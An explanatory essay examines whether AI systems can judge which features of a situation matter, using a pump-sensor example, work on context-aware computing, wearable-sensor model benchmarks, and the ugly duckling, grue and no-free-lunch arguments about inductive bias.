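# Context-dependent interpretation: can AI systems judge which aspects of a situation matter?

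## The claim and its parts

Context-dependent interpretation means deciding, given the circumstances, what a piece of data shows, how much that matters, and what to state as fact because of it. People have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) can do this for almost as long as computers have existed, and many writers say it cannot. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, grant that AI handles information and analysis increasingly well, but they leave expertise and judgement to people. They define contextual judgement as the ability to determine "what matters, for whom, and under what circumstances". They imagine a student who uses AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear and well structured but wrong, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, intermittent electricity and low public trust.

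Claims of this kind have several parts, though people usually state them as a single idea. Some parts may be true while others are false, and a small example makes them easier to separate.

### A pump with a doubled reading

In a hypothetical example, a waterworks pump has a vibration sensor fixed to its housing, and one evening the sensor reads twice its usual value. A bearing may be wearing out, or the pump may be under a heavy load because a crew cleaned the intake that afternoon. Or someone may have knocked the sensor loose during that visit, in which case the pump is running normally.

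All of these explanations are plausible. The pump engineer Heinz Bloch writes that the root cause of a rise in vibration may be a temporary hydraulic condition or a mechanical defect such as a bad bearing, and that how suddenly vibration rises can matter more than its absolute level. The bearing manufacturer SKF warns that a sensor on a badly seated magnetic base can bounce and produce false signals. Operating conditions alone can greatly change how much a pump vibrates. The Hydraulic Institute's *Pump Vibration & Troubleshooting Strategies, Part 2* (2023) includes measurements from a pump that, near its top speed, vibrated nearly twice as strongly at 71% of its most efficient flow rate as at 93%.

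A reading is the value a sensor delivers, such as a number, an image or a sound recording, before anyone says what it shows. Three more steps come between the doubled reading and any action the waterworks can take.

The label is a category that a person or a program assigns to a reading or a case. Here it is either "fault" or "no fault".

Another part is the valuation, which states how good or bad an outcome is in a given situation. If a town's water pump stops tonight because of a worn bearing and a spare pump is ready, the stoppage takes up a mechanic's morning. If the spare is away for repair, part of the town may have no water by dawn. The label "fault" and the wear on the bearing are the same in both cases, but the stoppage is much worse without the spare.

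An assertion is a statement that someone puts forward as true, that others may rely on, and that someone has to answer for. For example, an operator writes in the log that the pump has a bearing fault and must stay off, and the next shift reads the entry and leaves the pump off. In *Data as Representation*, McDonald and Gansky (2023) regard assertion as the most common use of data, in which people present data as fact, in some context, so that somebody will base a decision on it.

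Here, context means the facts about a situation that are relevant to interpreting something in it. The afternoon's cleaning is context for the doubled reading, but the colour of the pump house is not. Each step draws on different facts. The cleaning matters for the label. The missing spare matters for the valuation but is not evidence about whether the bearing is worn. How sure the operator should be before writing the log entry depends partly on what the next shift will do with it.

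### Training on labels and on text

A learned model is a program whose behaviour is set by adjusting numerical parameters on examples rather than by hand-written rules. This adjustment is called training. Suppose the waterworks wants a model that labels pump readings, and has records of past evenings. Each record contains the vibration *v*, as a multiple of its usual value; a number *c*, which is 1 if a crew had just cleaned the intake and 0 if not; and the label a mechanic gave after opening the pump. A simple model multiplies *v* and *c* by a weight each, adds the results and a constant, and gives the label "fault" if the total is above zero. Training starts with arbitrary values for these parameters. For each record, the training program computes the model's answer, measures its error against the mechanic's label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.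 It goes through the records many times.

Say that the process ends with this formula:

score = 2*v* − 3*c* − 3

A doubled reading on an ordinary evening scores 4 − 0 − 3 = 1, and the model labels it "fault". The same reading after a cleaning scores 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, and the model labels it "no fault". This is a simple example of weighting, which means letting some features of a situation count for more than others in reaching a result. If nobody had recorded the cleaning, the model would have no *c* to weight and would give a doubled reading the same label every time.

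Labels don't have to come from a mechanic. Google's *Datasets*, part of its teaching material on machine learning, separates direct labels, which record exactly what the model is meant to predict, from proxy labels, which stand in for it. "The mechanic found a worn bearing" would be a direct label, and "someone ordered a new bearing" a proxy. Software can also generate labels. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) describes a model for a large pump at a petrochemical plant in the Gulf region, built on measurements of vibration, temperature, flow, pressure and electrical current. The researchers created examples of trouble by picking random stretches of the data and pushing one sensor's values past its safe threshold. They also filtered out values from known sensor glitches. In a data set made this way, a threshold determines what counts as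 an alert, and filtering would remove readings from a sensor known to be loose before training began.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, needs no separate labels for the first and largest part of its training, because text supplies its own answers. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, *w*₁ to *w*ₜ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training shifts the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Developers then adjust the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement, a method that rewards outputs which people or automatic graders score highly. Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the training material as public information from the internet, public and private data sets,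 and synthetic data, meaning data that software produced. Unlike the three-parameter pump model, a language model can take in whatever someone writes down for it, so an operator could give it the maintenance log along with the reading. (Engineers call such input "context" too, which is a narrower use of the word.)

### The argument in five premises

The case for leaving labels, valuations and assertions to people, assembled from the points its defenders make, runs as follows.

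1. Readings do not fix labels, valuations or assertions.
2. Choosing among the possible labels, valuations and assertions means letting some features of the situation count for more than others.
3. Which features should count depends on the whole situation, and nobody can list them in advance.
4. Sensors deliver only what their makers built them to measure, and learned models only repeat weightings that training fixed.
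5. People can weigh the whole situation.

Therefore only people can make these judgements.

"Judgement" here means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, though some philosophers ask for a good deal more.

The pump illustrates premise 1, because a doubled reading is compatible with a worn bearing, a heavy load and a loose sensor. VIStology's *The Challenge* quotes a stronger version of the point from Mieczyslaw Kokar and Mica Endsley, who study how people and machines keep track of situations: "Without goals, sensed data has no independent meaning". Premise 2 describes how people still get from the reading to an answer. An operator who logs a fault has given more weight to the vibration than to the cleaning, while a colleague with the same facts who attributes the reading to the load has done the reverse.

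Premise 3 is the claim that no catalogue of the relevant facts could be complete, which is stronger than the claim that there are many of them. The Hydraulic Institute lists twelve background questions for anyone investigating a vibrating pump, from the number of vanes on the impeller to whether identical pumps behave the same way, and it adds that its catalogue of possible measurements is incomplete. A defender of premise 3 would say that no additions could complete it, because the next case may depend on something that nobody thought to include, such as a ladder that a mechanic left leaning against the pipe. On this view, whether the ladder is relevant depends on everything else going on in the pump house.

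Premise 4 contains two different claims. One is about sensors, and it holds that a vibration sensor will never register that the spare pump is away for repair. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues more broadly that large-scale data collection requires standardised categories and so systematically leaves out certain kinds of information. *Why human judgement still matters in AI-powered finance*, a TechRadar article by a software executive, gives an example from company accounts, where a jump in supplier costs may look like a contract problem to anyone who does not know that it follows from a decision in a leadership meeting.

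The half about models concerns what happens after the data are collected. In the small pump model, the weights 2 and −3 are fixed when training ends and apply to every later evening. On an evening when the crew has cleaned the intake and the bearing is also failing, the model's label is "no fault". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) defend a similar view of far larger systems in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that language models follow statistical patterns in text and form no beliefs about the world, and that more data and parameters refine the estimates without changing the kind of computation.

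Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, holds that awareness of context "remains a uniquely human strength", according to the school's *Why human judgement is essential in the age of AI*. Premise 5 is the weaker claim that people have this ability, however often they use it well. *Data in context* (2021), a review of psychological research on the operators of industrial plants, describes putting data in context as a major challenge for them and reports characteristic limits and biases in how people gather and combine information.

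Premises 1 to 3 describe the task, and their truth doesn't depend on whether a machine or a person, such as the night operator, performs it. Only premises 4 and 5 distinguish people from machines. A reader can therefore accept that a doubled reading proves nothing by itself, and that its meaning depends on context, but still reject the conclusion. The word "only" in the conclusion depends on premise 4.

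### Three versions of the conclusion

"Only people can make these judgements" could mean at least three things. The in-principle claim is that no machine could ever judge which aspects of a situation matter. The present-day claim is that today's models do not judge this reliably enough to work without people. The source claim is that the standards a model uses to weigh features came from people, whatever the model then does on its own.

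According to the in-principle claim, no future system at the waterworks could take in the situation and work out that the sensor is loose. According to the present-day claim, such a system is possible, but the ones on sale now make too many mistakes for the waterworks to send the night operator home. The source claim would be true even of a model that got every evening right, if it relied on labels that mechanics wrote and priorities that the waterworks set.

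Writers often fail to separate these three claims, though each needs its own evidence. In another article for London Business School, Likierman says that machines lack consciousness, are poor at identifying relevance through context, and need humans to set their goals and check their data. The remark about consciousness belongs with the in-principle claim, the one about relevance with the present-day claim, and the one about goals with the source claim.

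A test result can be evidence about one of the three claims without bearing on the other two. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) presents 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of industrial machine, asking which sensors give early warning of a given fault and which faults a given sensor can reveal. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a selected subset. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 60.4% on the 2,667 questions with a single right answer, but 44.2% when the researchers reworded the questions and changed the order and lettering of the options. These scores are evidence about the present-day claim as of mid-2025, though developers have since replaced the models tested. They don't bear on the in-principle claim, because a low score shows only what o1 failed to do. Even a perfect score would not refute the source claim, because the researchers took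 the right answers from human experts and from documents of ISO, the international standards body.

If the structural argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is sound, language models do not judge, in the demanding sense of forming and testing beliefs, and greater scale will not change that. But the researchers also accept that scale brings a model's outputs closer to human ones. Their argument therefore does not establish the present-day claim, which requires that a language model would mislabel the pump more often than the operator would. It also does not cover machines that work on other principles, so the in-principle claim needs a further argument.

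*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) draws on Peter Drucker's classic account of executives and later work on the organisational politics of strategic decisions. This research supports paying attention to who sets the objectives and who can challenge them. The paper concludes that the research does not establish that executive judgement is wholly non-computational or that every relevant task must stay with a human.

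The useful evidence for the source claim is about where a model's standards came from. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that a system can correctly determine that a proposal meets a rubric, a written list of criteria, without establishing that the rubric captures what the organisation ought to care about. If people wrote the rubric, the source claim holds for that system, but the system may still apply the rubric well. An apprentice mechanic also takes standards from other people and can still diagnose a pump. Tracing a model's standards back to people may take some work, because AI developers now routinely use AI tools to generate training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a person may be several steps removed from a given label.

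Each version can also apply to some of the three steps and not to others. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) expects the best AI eventually to surpass people at fact-based tasks, but value judgements to remain largely with humans. Someone who agrees could let an AI system apply the label "fault" and leave people to decide how much a dry tap matters. The essay *Heavy is the Head* is mainly concerned with assertion. It treats missing information as a technical problem that is shrinking, and argues that the lasting difficulty is that nobody answers for a decision an AI system made. That objection would apply even to a pump model that never mislabelled a bearing, because the next shift would still have a log entry that nobody answers for.

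## What sensors record and what counts as context

In 2002, researchers were developing "context-aware" systems, which use sensors to respond to their surroundings, and one hope was for phones that would not ring in the theatre. In *Some Problems with the Notion of Context-Aware Computing*, an article published that year in *Communications of the ACM*, the interaction designer Thomas Erickson imagined a phone that could detect that it was lying still, in the dark, with loud sound around it. He pointed out that detecting these things is very different from knowing that one is in a theatre. Someone who knows that also knows when to talk, when to clap and when to leave. A phone in a coat hanging in a nightclub cloakroom could give the same three readings, which is an example of premise 1.

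Two of Erickson's other examples concern systems that act on their readings. In one, a woman is finishing a sales pitch when the slide her clients are watching is replaced by a screensaver. In the other, a man pulls over in a rental car and gets out to buy a newspaper, leaving the engine running. The car's sensors register a closed door and a running engine, and the doors lock. Later rental cars waited for a press on the accelerator or a weight on the driver's seat before locking, but a dog or a toddler could still set off the locks. Erickson doubted that adding rules in this way would ever produce anything resembling human awareness, and worried that it would make the systems harder to understand.

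Erickson attributes both failures to missing common sense, but only the car lacked the relevant information. None of its sensors registered whether anybody was inside, so a new sensor could have helped the driver. The saleswoman's computer already had the relevant information because it was displaying the slide, but the screensaver's rule didn't use it. She needed a rule that did.

Erickson proposed that machines gather cues and people interpret them. Someone who calls a colleague would hear that "Lee has been motionless in a dim place with high ambient sound" for 45 minutes, and would then decide whether to disturb Lee. The caller has the same readings as the phone, but also knows something about Lee and about what people do in dark, noisy places. The proposal therefore implies that machines were limited more by interpretation than by sensing. Erickson doubted that anyone could build context-aware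 systems that rarely fail, but called it an open question, so the claim applies to the computers of 2002 and not necessarily to later ones.

### Two views of context

Paul Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, made the deeper objection that engineers had misunderstood what context is. They defined it by lists. One early list consisted of location and the identity of nearby people and objects, and others added time, lighting, noise or network connection. Dourish identified four assumptions behind these lists and disputed each one.

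| The engineers' assumption | Dourish's view |
|---|---|
| Context is information, which software can encode like any other information. | Context is a relation. A fact is relevant, or not, to some particular activity. |
| Designers can delimit it in advance for a given application. | Its scope changes as the activity goes on. |
| It is stable, so designers can settle once and for all which facts are relevant. | It is particular to each occasion and to the people taking part. |
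| It is separate from the activity, which happens "within" it. | It arises from the activity, and the participants keep it going. |

Dourish gives the example of two people talking about a book. The book's author is central to the conversation, and the scorer of the winning goal in the 1953 FA Cup final is irrelevant, unless the book is about sporting trivia. Other facts, such as the author's coming visit to a local bookshop, fall in between. Any of these can become more or less relevant as the conversation goes on. The speakers' location, for example, is background until one of them remarks that the place is too public and suggests going elsewhere, which makes it the subject.

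This view comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their everyday conduct orderly and understandable to one another. Dourish sees context as something people do together, so a longer list of facts would not help a computer capture it.

The two speakers in the conversation were in a public place before either of them mentioned it, and a satellite receiver could already have recorded their location, though nobody could have known beforehand whether it would matter. The example is therefore a strong objection to a system whose designers decide at the start which facts are relevant, but a much weaker one to a system that records widely and decides later what is relevant.

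Recording widely also creates problems. In *Making Sense of Sensing Systems*, Bellotti, Back and colleagues (2002) criticised a conference system that logged where people were and when they came and went, and shared this with other attendees, with nothing to remind people that it was doing so.

### What Bellotti and Edwards would leave to users

Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, argued that systems can neither sense nor infer some human aspects of context. They wrote that a system can measure a room's temperature but cannot tell when the room is too hot. Someone back from a jog may find the usual setting stifling, and two people who share a house may keep reversing each other's heating settings. A system can also store the formal relationship between a manager and an assistant without registering whether the manager trusts the assistant,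 or with what.

Their practical advice depends on how much doubt there is about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system may act if the user can easily correct it. If the doubt is significant, it should ask for confirmation first. If it has no real basis for an inference, it should offer a choice of actions. It should always show people what it has registered, how it did so, and what it is about to do.

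This is sensible, but it requires a fairly good estimate of how doubtful a case is. The rental car's rule could not have flagged the newspaper stop as doubtful.

### What a bare number leaves out

*The value of meta-data for water resource recovery facilities* (Aguado, Blumensaat and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a wastewater plant sensor that reports 42.0 to show how little a value means alone. To interpret it, an engineer needs to know why the plant takes the measurement, what physical principle the sensor uses, and the measurement's range and resolution. The engineer also needs the sensor's maintenance history, some indication of the signal's quality, and the place, time and circumstances of the measurement. The water industry calls this information metadata.

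Plants can record nearly all of this. Modern sensors often transmit their own technical details, and staff can log each cleaning and calibration. Events outside the plant, such as a storm, a toxic spill or a large social gathering upstream, can also change what a signal means, but they are harder to record because it is usually the staff who know about them. Aguado and colleagues report that much of this information is rarely available in practice. Analysts then depend on the memories of people at the site, and old data can become useless for most purposes within a year. *Data about data*, which describes a later report by the same industry task group, finds that structured metadata is still not routine in most plants.

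Technicians test a pH sensor by dipping it in a solution of pH 7 and noting the voltage, called the offset. The white paper gives data from two years of such tests on two sensors. An offset of −11.4 millivolts at around day 180 was due to normal drift, which calibration corrects, but one of −11.5 millivolts at day 510 was due to irreversible damage, which meant replacing the sensor. The two values are practically identical, so only the whole series of earlier offsets can distinguish drift from damage.

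So premise 1 is true of a single reading but gets weaker as the record grows. No single offset determines the label "damaged", but the series nearly does. No plant can guarantee that its record is complete, however. Aguado and colleagues accept that it is hard to say which metadata to keep when nobody knows what engineers will ask in future, which is an example of Dourish's second point.

### Models that read sensor data

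Researchers at Apple tested a setup similar to Erickson's phone in *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition* (Demirel, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025). They used 20-second recordings of sound and motion from twelve activities, such as washing dishes, playing basketball and watching television. One model captioned the sound, another labelled it, and a third guessed the activity from the motion sensors. A language model then read these outputs as text and chose among the twelve activities.

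After seeing one worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 60% of the time from the sound captions alone and 63% of the time with all three inputs, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Adding facts such as whether the person was indoors raised accuracy to 68%, though the researchers had made up those facts to imitate what sensors might supply. The test set was small and the margins of error overlap. Still, nobody had trained Gemini for this task, and it did roughly what Erickson expected of the caller, combining a few crude cues with general knowledge of what people do.

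Other systems learn from the readings directly. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025), in *SensorLM*, trained a model on 59.7 million hours of data from wrist devices worn by more than 103,000 people. Such data do not come with descriptions, so software generated captions of three kinds: statistics, such as the mean heart rate; patterns, such as trends and spikes; and events, such as a bike ride from minute 550 to minute 561 or a mood that the wearer had logged. One network turns a day of readings into a vector *s*, which is a list of numbers, and another turns a caption into a vector *v*. For each recording *i*, training reduces the quantity

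−log [ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)/τ) ]

where sim measures how alike two vectors are and τ is a scaling constant. The quantity falls as a recording's vector moves towards its own caption and away from the captions of other recordings. (Training also applies the same formula from captions to recordings, and rewards the model for writing the right caption.) To name an activity, the model picks the name whose vector is closest to the recording.

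SensorLM scored 0.84 at identifying which of 20 activities a person was doing, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.64 at sorting activities by their environment, a task closer to judging whether someone is in a theatre. A version that Zhang and colleagues trained on statistics and patterns alone scored 0.49 on the activities, no better than chance. The model could identify activities only after training on captions that named them, which fits both premise 1 and the source claim.

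Premise 4 is right that sensors deliver only the readings their makers built them to measure, but a model can often infer much more from those readings. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SensorFM to reconstruct missing stretches of wearable data, using over a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people. They then used it to predict 35 facts about people's health, habits and demographics, including several that no wrist sensor measures, such as insulin resistance. SensorFM beat models built on hand-designed features in 34 of the 35 tasks, but it beat predictions from demographic facts such as age in only 24 of 30, so for some conditions the sensors added little.

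The researchers also had a language model write health summaries for 31 real people. Four clinicians rated the summaries as safer and better suited to the person's context when the language model had SensorFM's predictions than when it read the wearable data by itself.

Language models have a different advantage on data from new people. *SensingAgents* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that interpret motion sensors worn on several parts of the body. The system reached 79.5% accuracy without any labelled training examples. Conventional classifiers did better on people whose data they had trained on, but the accuracy of two of them fell by 13.9% and 28.3% on new people because they had learned the habits of particular wearers. *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) reports the same pattern.

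A few designs keep Erickson's division of labour but replace the person with a model. In *Affective Agent* (2026), one layer of software summarises five-minute stretches of bodily signals and rates the signal's quality, the kind of metadata the water engineers want. Small classifiers add estimates of stress, mental load and whether the wearer is comfortable with the temperature. A language model then weighs these estimates against the surroundings and its memory of the wearer, and decides whether to act. The comfort estimate addresses Bellotti and Edwards's example of the room that is too hot. It might well detect the jogger's discomfort, but it would not resolve the disagreement between two people sharing a thermostat.

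### Missing facts and misread facts

When a model gets a situation wrong, either the record lacks the fact that mattered or the model misread that fact. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these causes experimentally in *WearableQA*. They wrote 4,084 questions, each with ten possible answers, about the wearable records of 200 real people, covering up to 500 days per person. Fourteen models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%.

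When the researchers withheld the wearable data from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, its score fell from 60.2% to 17.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Greater intelligence can't make up for missing data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.2% with the complete data and 71.3% when it could also run calculations in Python. It had the necessary facts both times, but without Python it was bad at extracting them from long columns of numbers.

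Models also misread a record by relying on what is usually true. Lee and colleagues asked them how strongly two signals were related in one person's data. Some pairs, such as steps and energy burned, are related almost by definition. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress, the relationship varies from person to person. The relationships in both groups were equally strong, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 87.8% of the first group and 36.3% of the second. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 98.2% and 94.2%, so the weakness had almost gone within one family of models. Developers have released stronger models since.

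More sensor data can make a model's interpretation worse. In the Apple test, a smaller language model recognised 60% of the television clips from the sound captions and 70% from the sound labels, but only 20% when given both and the motion guesses. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoAVU* that models which take in both video and sound rely heavily on the pictures and often neglect the sound. Further training on suitable examples improved their performance by up to 113%.

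Some apparent errors belong to neither group. In *Beyond Confusion*, Geissler, Nshimyimana and colleagues (2024) found stretches in six standard activity data sets that none of six methods classified correctly. They traced many of these errors to the data sets themselves, such as overlapping categories or people labeled as still while they were fidgeting.

Better models reduce misreading, but missing facts have to come from another source, and often the only source is a person. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) examines whether a sensor wearer's brief description of how they feel, typically three words, carries information related to what the sensors record. But a person who works from the same sensor record as a model lacks the same facts. The night operator at the waterworks can't learn from a vibration sensor that the spare pump is away, and whoever tells the operator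 could also type it in for a model. People on the spot have an advantage because they can look around and ask questions. A machine with more sensors, or with someone to ask, would share some of that advantage.

### Dourish's four points today

Dourish first argued that facts are context only in relation to an activity. Current models can handle this, at least when given the question. When Lee and colleagues removed only the older part of each person's history, Claude's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 39.8% on questions that depended on it, and stayed at 58% on questions about a recent period. The older history was context only for the first kind of question, and nobody had to mark it as such.

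The second point, that nobody can delimit context in advance, now applies more to the sensors than to the models. A language model can take as input anything that someone can put into words, and *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that draws on sensor data on demand. In the Apple test, Gemini still reached 58% without the list of twelve activities. But somebody chose the sensors beforehand. *SensorPersona* (2026) builds a description of a phone's owner from seven types of data, and the description leaves out anything those seven don't capture, unless someone says it aloud near the microphone.

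Researchers can now measure how far models treat each occasion as particular, as the third point requires. One measure is the gap between obvious and personal pairs of signals, which fell from 51.5 points to 4 between two versions of Gemini. The language model in *TRACE* (2026), a system for recognising activities in smart homes, can sometimes work out what is happening in an unfamiliar home, but only if the earlier stages of the system have summarised the sensor data well.

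Researchers have largely not addressed the fourth point, that context arises from the activity itself. Demirel and colleagues gave their model "extra context" as a separate input, which is the separation Dourish rejected. In their test and in WearableQA, the activity was over before any model read the record, and the researchers had already decided the right answer. In a conversation, both the record and the question keep changing. Someone whose sleep data look alarming may reply that the baby was ill, and from then on the baby's illness affects how both sides interpret the data. To test a model on this, researchers would have to let it take part in the conversation and judge its answers by what the person went on to say.

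## Why data do not say which features matter

A complete record of the pump would not show which past evenings are most like tonight. Suppose tonight's reading is double the usual value and a crew has just cleaned the intake. On one earlier evening the reading was also double, but there had been no cleaning, and the bearing turned out to be worn. On another the reading was normal, a crew had cleaned the intake, and the bearing was sound. Tonight shares one recorded fact with each of them, so counting shared facts gives a tie. There is a proof that counting alone can't break the tie, even if more facts are recorded.

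### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe published the proof in 1969 and named it after Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Ugly Duckling". The proof treats a property as the class of objects that have it, so "white" is the class of white things. Each of *n* objects can be either in or out of a class, so there are 2ⁿ possible classes.

Any two distinct objects appear together in 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other *n* − 2 objects can be either in or out of a class that contains both. This number is the same for every pair. So if similarity means the number of shared properties, and every property counts equally, then every pair of objects is equally similar.

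Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, form eight classes: the empty class, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. Any two of the birds share two classes, so every pair is equally similar by this count. If {A, B} gets a weight of 5 and every other class keeps a weight of 1, the swans are more similar to each other than either is to the duckling.

| Pair | Classes containing both | Score with equal weights | Score when {A, B} has weight 5 |
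|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B}, {A, B, D} | 2 | 6 |
| A and D | {A, D}, {A, B, D} | 2 | 2 |
| B and D | {B, D}, {A, B, D} | 2 | 2 |

Anyone who can tell the birds apart can build a property for any class of them, including {A, D}, by combining their features with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose that swan A has a ring on its leg and the other two birds don't. Then "ringed or not white" is true of A and the duckling and false of B. This property may seem less real than "white" or "long-necked", and it is reasonable to dismiss it as contrived, but dismissing it means giving it a weight of zero. Two swans are more alike than a swan and a duckling, but the theorem implies that nobody can reach that answer while treating all properties equally.

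A formula can set the weights, so nobody has to rank the classes by hand. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats classes as the outputs of computer programs and gives each program a weight of e^(−β × length). When β is zero, length makes no difference and Watanabe's tie returns. As β grows, classes with short descriptions count for more. This automatically favours "swan" over "ringed or not white", but only in a language where "swan" is the shorter description.

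### Grue and similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already shown that predictions from the same data can depend on the choice of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out the argument. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time *t* is green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", which applies to a thing if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that the next emerald will be green and the second implies that it will be blue.

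Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. He also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone whose language began with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so grammar and logic can't determine which one is right.

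The waterworks has the same problem. Its records support the rule that a doubled reading on an ordinary evening means a fault. They equally support a rule no engineer would consider, that such a reading means a fault until the end of this year and a loose sensor from then on. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past predictions. This describes how people choose but doesn't prove that they choose correctly. On this account, the preference comes from the history of a language, so a language model can learn it from human text, where "green" is common and "grue" appears almost only in philosophy.

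In a 1972 essay, Goodman went further and dismissed similarity as useless unless someone specifies which respects count. His example is airport baggage. A spectator may notice shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and ownership, so they will disagree about which bags are most alike.

The psychologist Amos Tversky later gave similarity an exact form that allows for this. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features of two objects *a* and *b*, then

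similarity(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

The three terms cover the features that the objects share, those that only *a* has, and those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β set how much each term counts. Because α and β can differ, the formula allows similarity to depend on the direction of the comparison. People typically rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, which puzzled earlier theorists. Later experiments by Douglas Medin and colleagues suggested that people sometimes don't settle which respects count until they are making the comparison.

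Tversky's work weakens Goodman's dismissal of similarity, since the idea is workable once the weights can vary with the context. It also supports premise 2, because the formula cannot be used to calculate similarity until someone or something supplies *f*.

### No free lunch in learning

Learning from examples has the same gap. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and a learner sees the correct labels for *m* of the inputs. A target function assigns a label to every input, so *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ target functions agree with what the learner has seen. For any unseen input, each label is correct under *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions, so any guess the learner makes is right under one *k*th of them.

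Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as on a clock face. A function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* fits these examples and turns 0 into 0, which is the answer most people would give. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits them, but it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values for 0.

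David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. The theorems imply that if all target functions are equally likely, every learning algorithm for a task with two labels has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on cases outside its training data, which is no better than tossing a coin.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

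Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means training each one on part of the data, testing it on the rest and keeping the best. Anti-cross-validation follows the same procedure but keeps the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) concludes that anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation over all target functions.

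Nobody would choose an algorithm that way, because the argument for doing so assumes that all target functions are equally likely. Critics have pointed out that learning is impossible in a world where this assumption holds. Even if doubled readings had meant worn bearings on a million evenings, the chance that they would mean the same the next evening would still be fifty-fifty. Wolpert uses the assumption as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that the real world is like this, but adds that knowing the world is more orderly is not enough to identify which algorithm suits it.

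Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the equal-likelihood assumption as unmotivated but keep a weaker result that doesn't need it. Every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Premise 2 needs only this weaker result, which is much harder to dispute.

The most hopeful response is that a learner may need no bias except a preference for simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that this preference is enough for learning wherever the data really are simple. Ebtekar and colleagues also favour short programs, but they deny that experience alone could justify doing so, because a learner's past problems are also data, and the same counting argument applies to inferring the next problem from them. They accept that simplicity depends on the language of description, and propose measuring it relative to everything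 the learner already has access to, which for a program could include its own code, its files and the internet.

### Where a model's weightings come from

A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The small pump model, with its score of 2*v* − 3*c* − 3, has one. Suppose its records contain only normal and doubled readings, with and without a cleaning, and the mechanic found a fault only when the reading was double without a cleaning. The formula fits all of these records, and so does the rule "never report a fault after a cleaning". If the vibration then rises to four times its usual value after a cleaning, the formula gives 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, which means "fault", while the rule gives "no fault". The model reports a fault because its designer chose a formula that adds up weighted features.

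A model's weightings have several such sources.

| Source | What it contributes | In the pump model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The patterns the model can represent, or learns most easily | A cleaning lowers the score by the same amount at every level of vibration |
| Training data | The cases and features available to learn from | The evenings on record, and whether anyone noted the cleaning |
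| Objective | What training treats as an error, and how serious each error is | Whether a missed fault counts for more than a false alarm |
| Labels | The answers that training rewards | What the mechanic found inside the pump |
| Human feedback | Which outputs people prefer | Nothing, unless operators rate the alarms |

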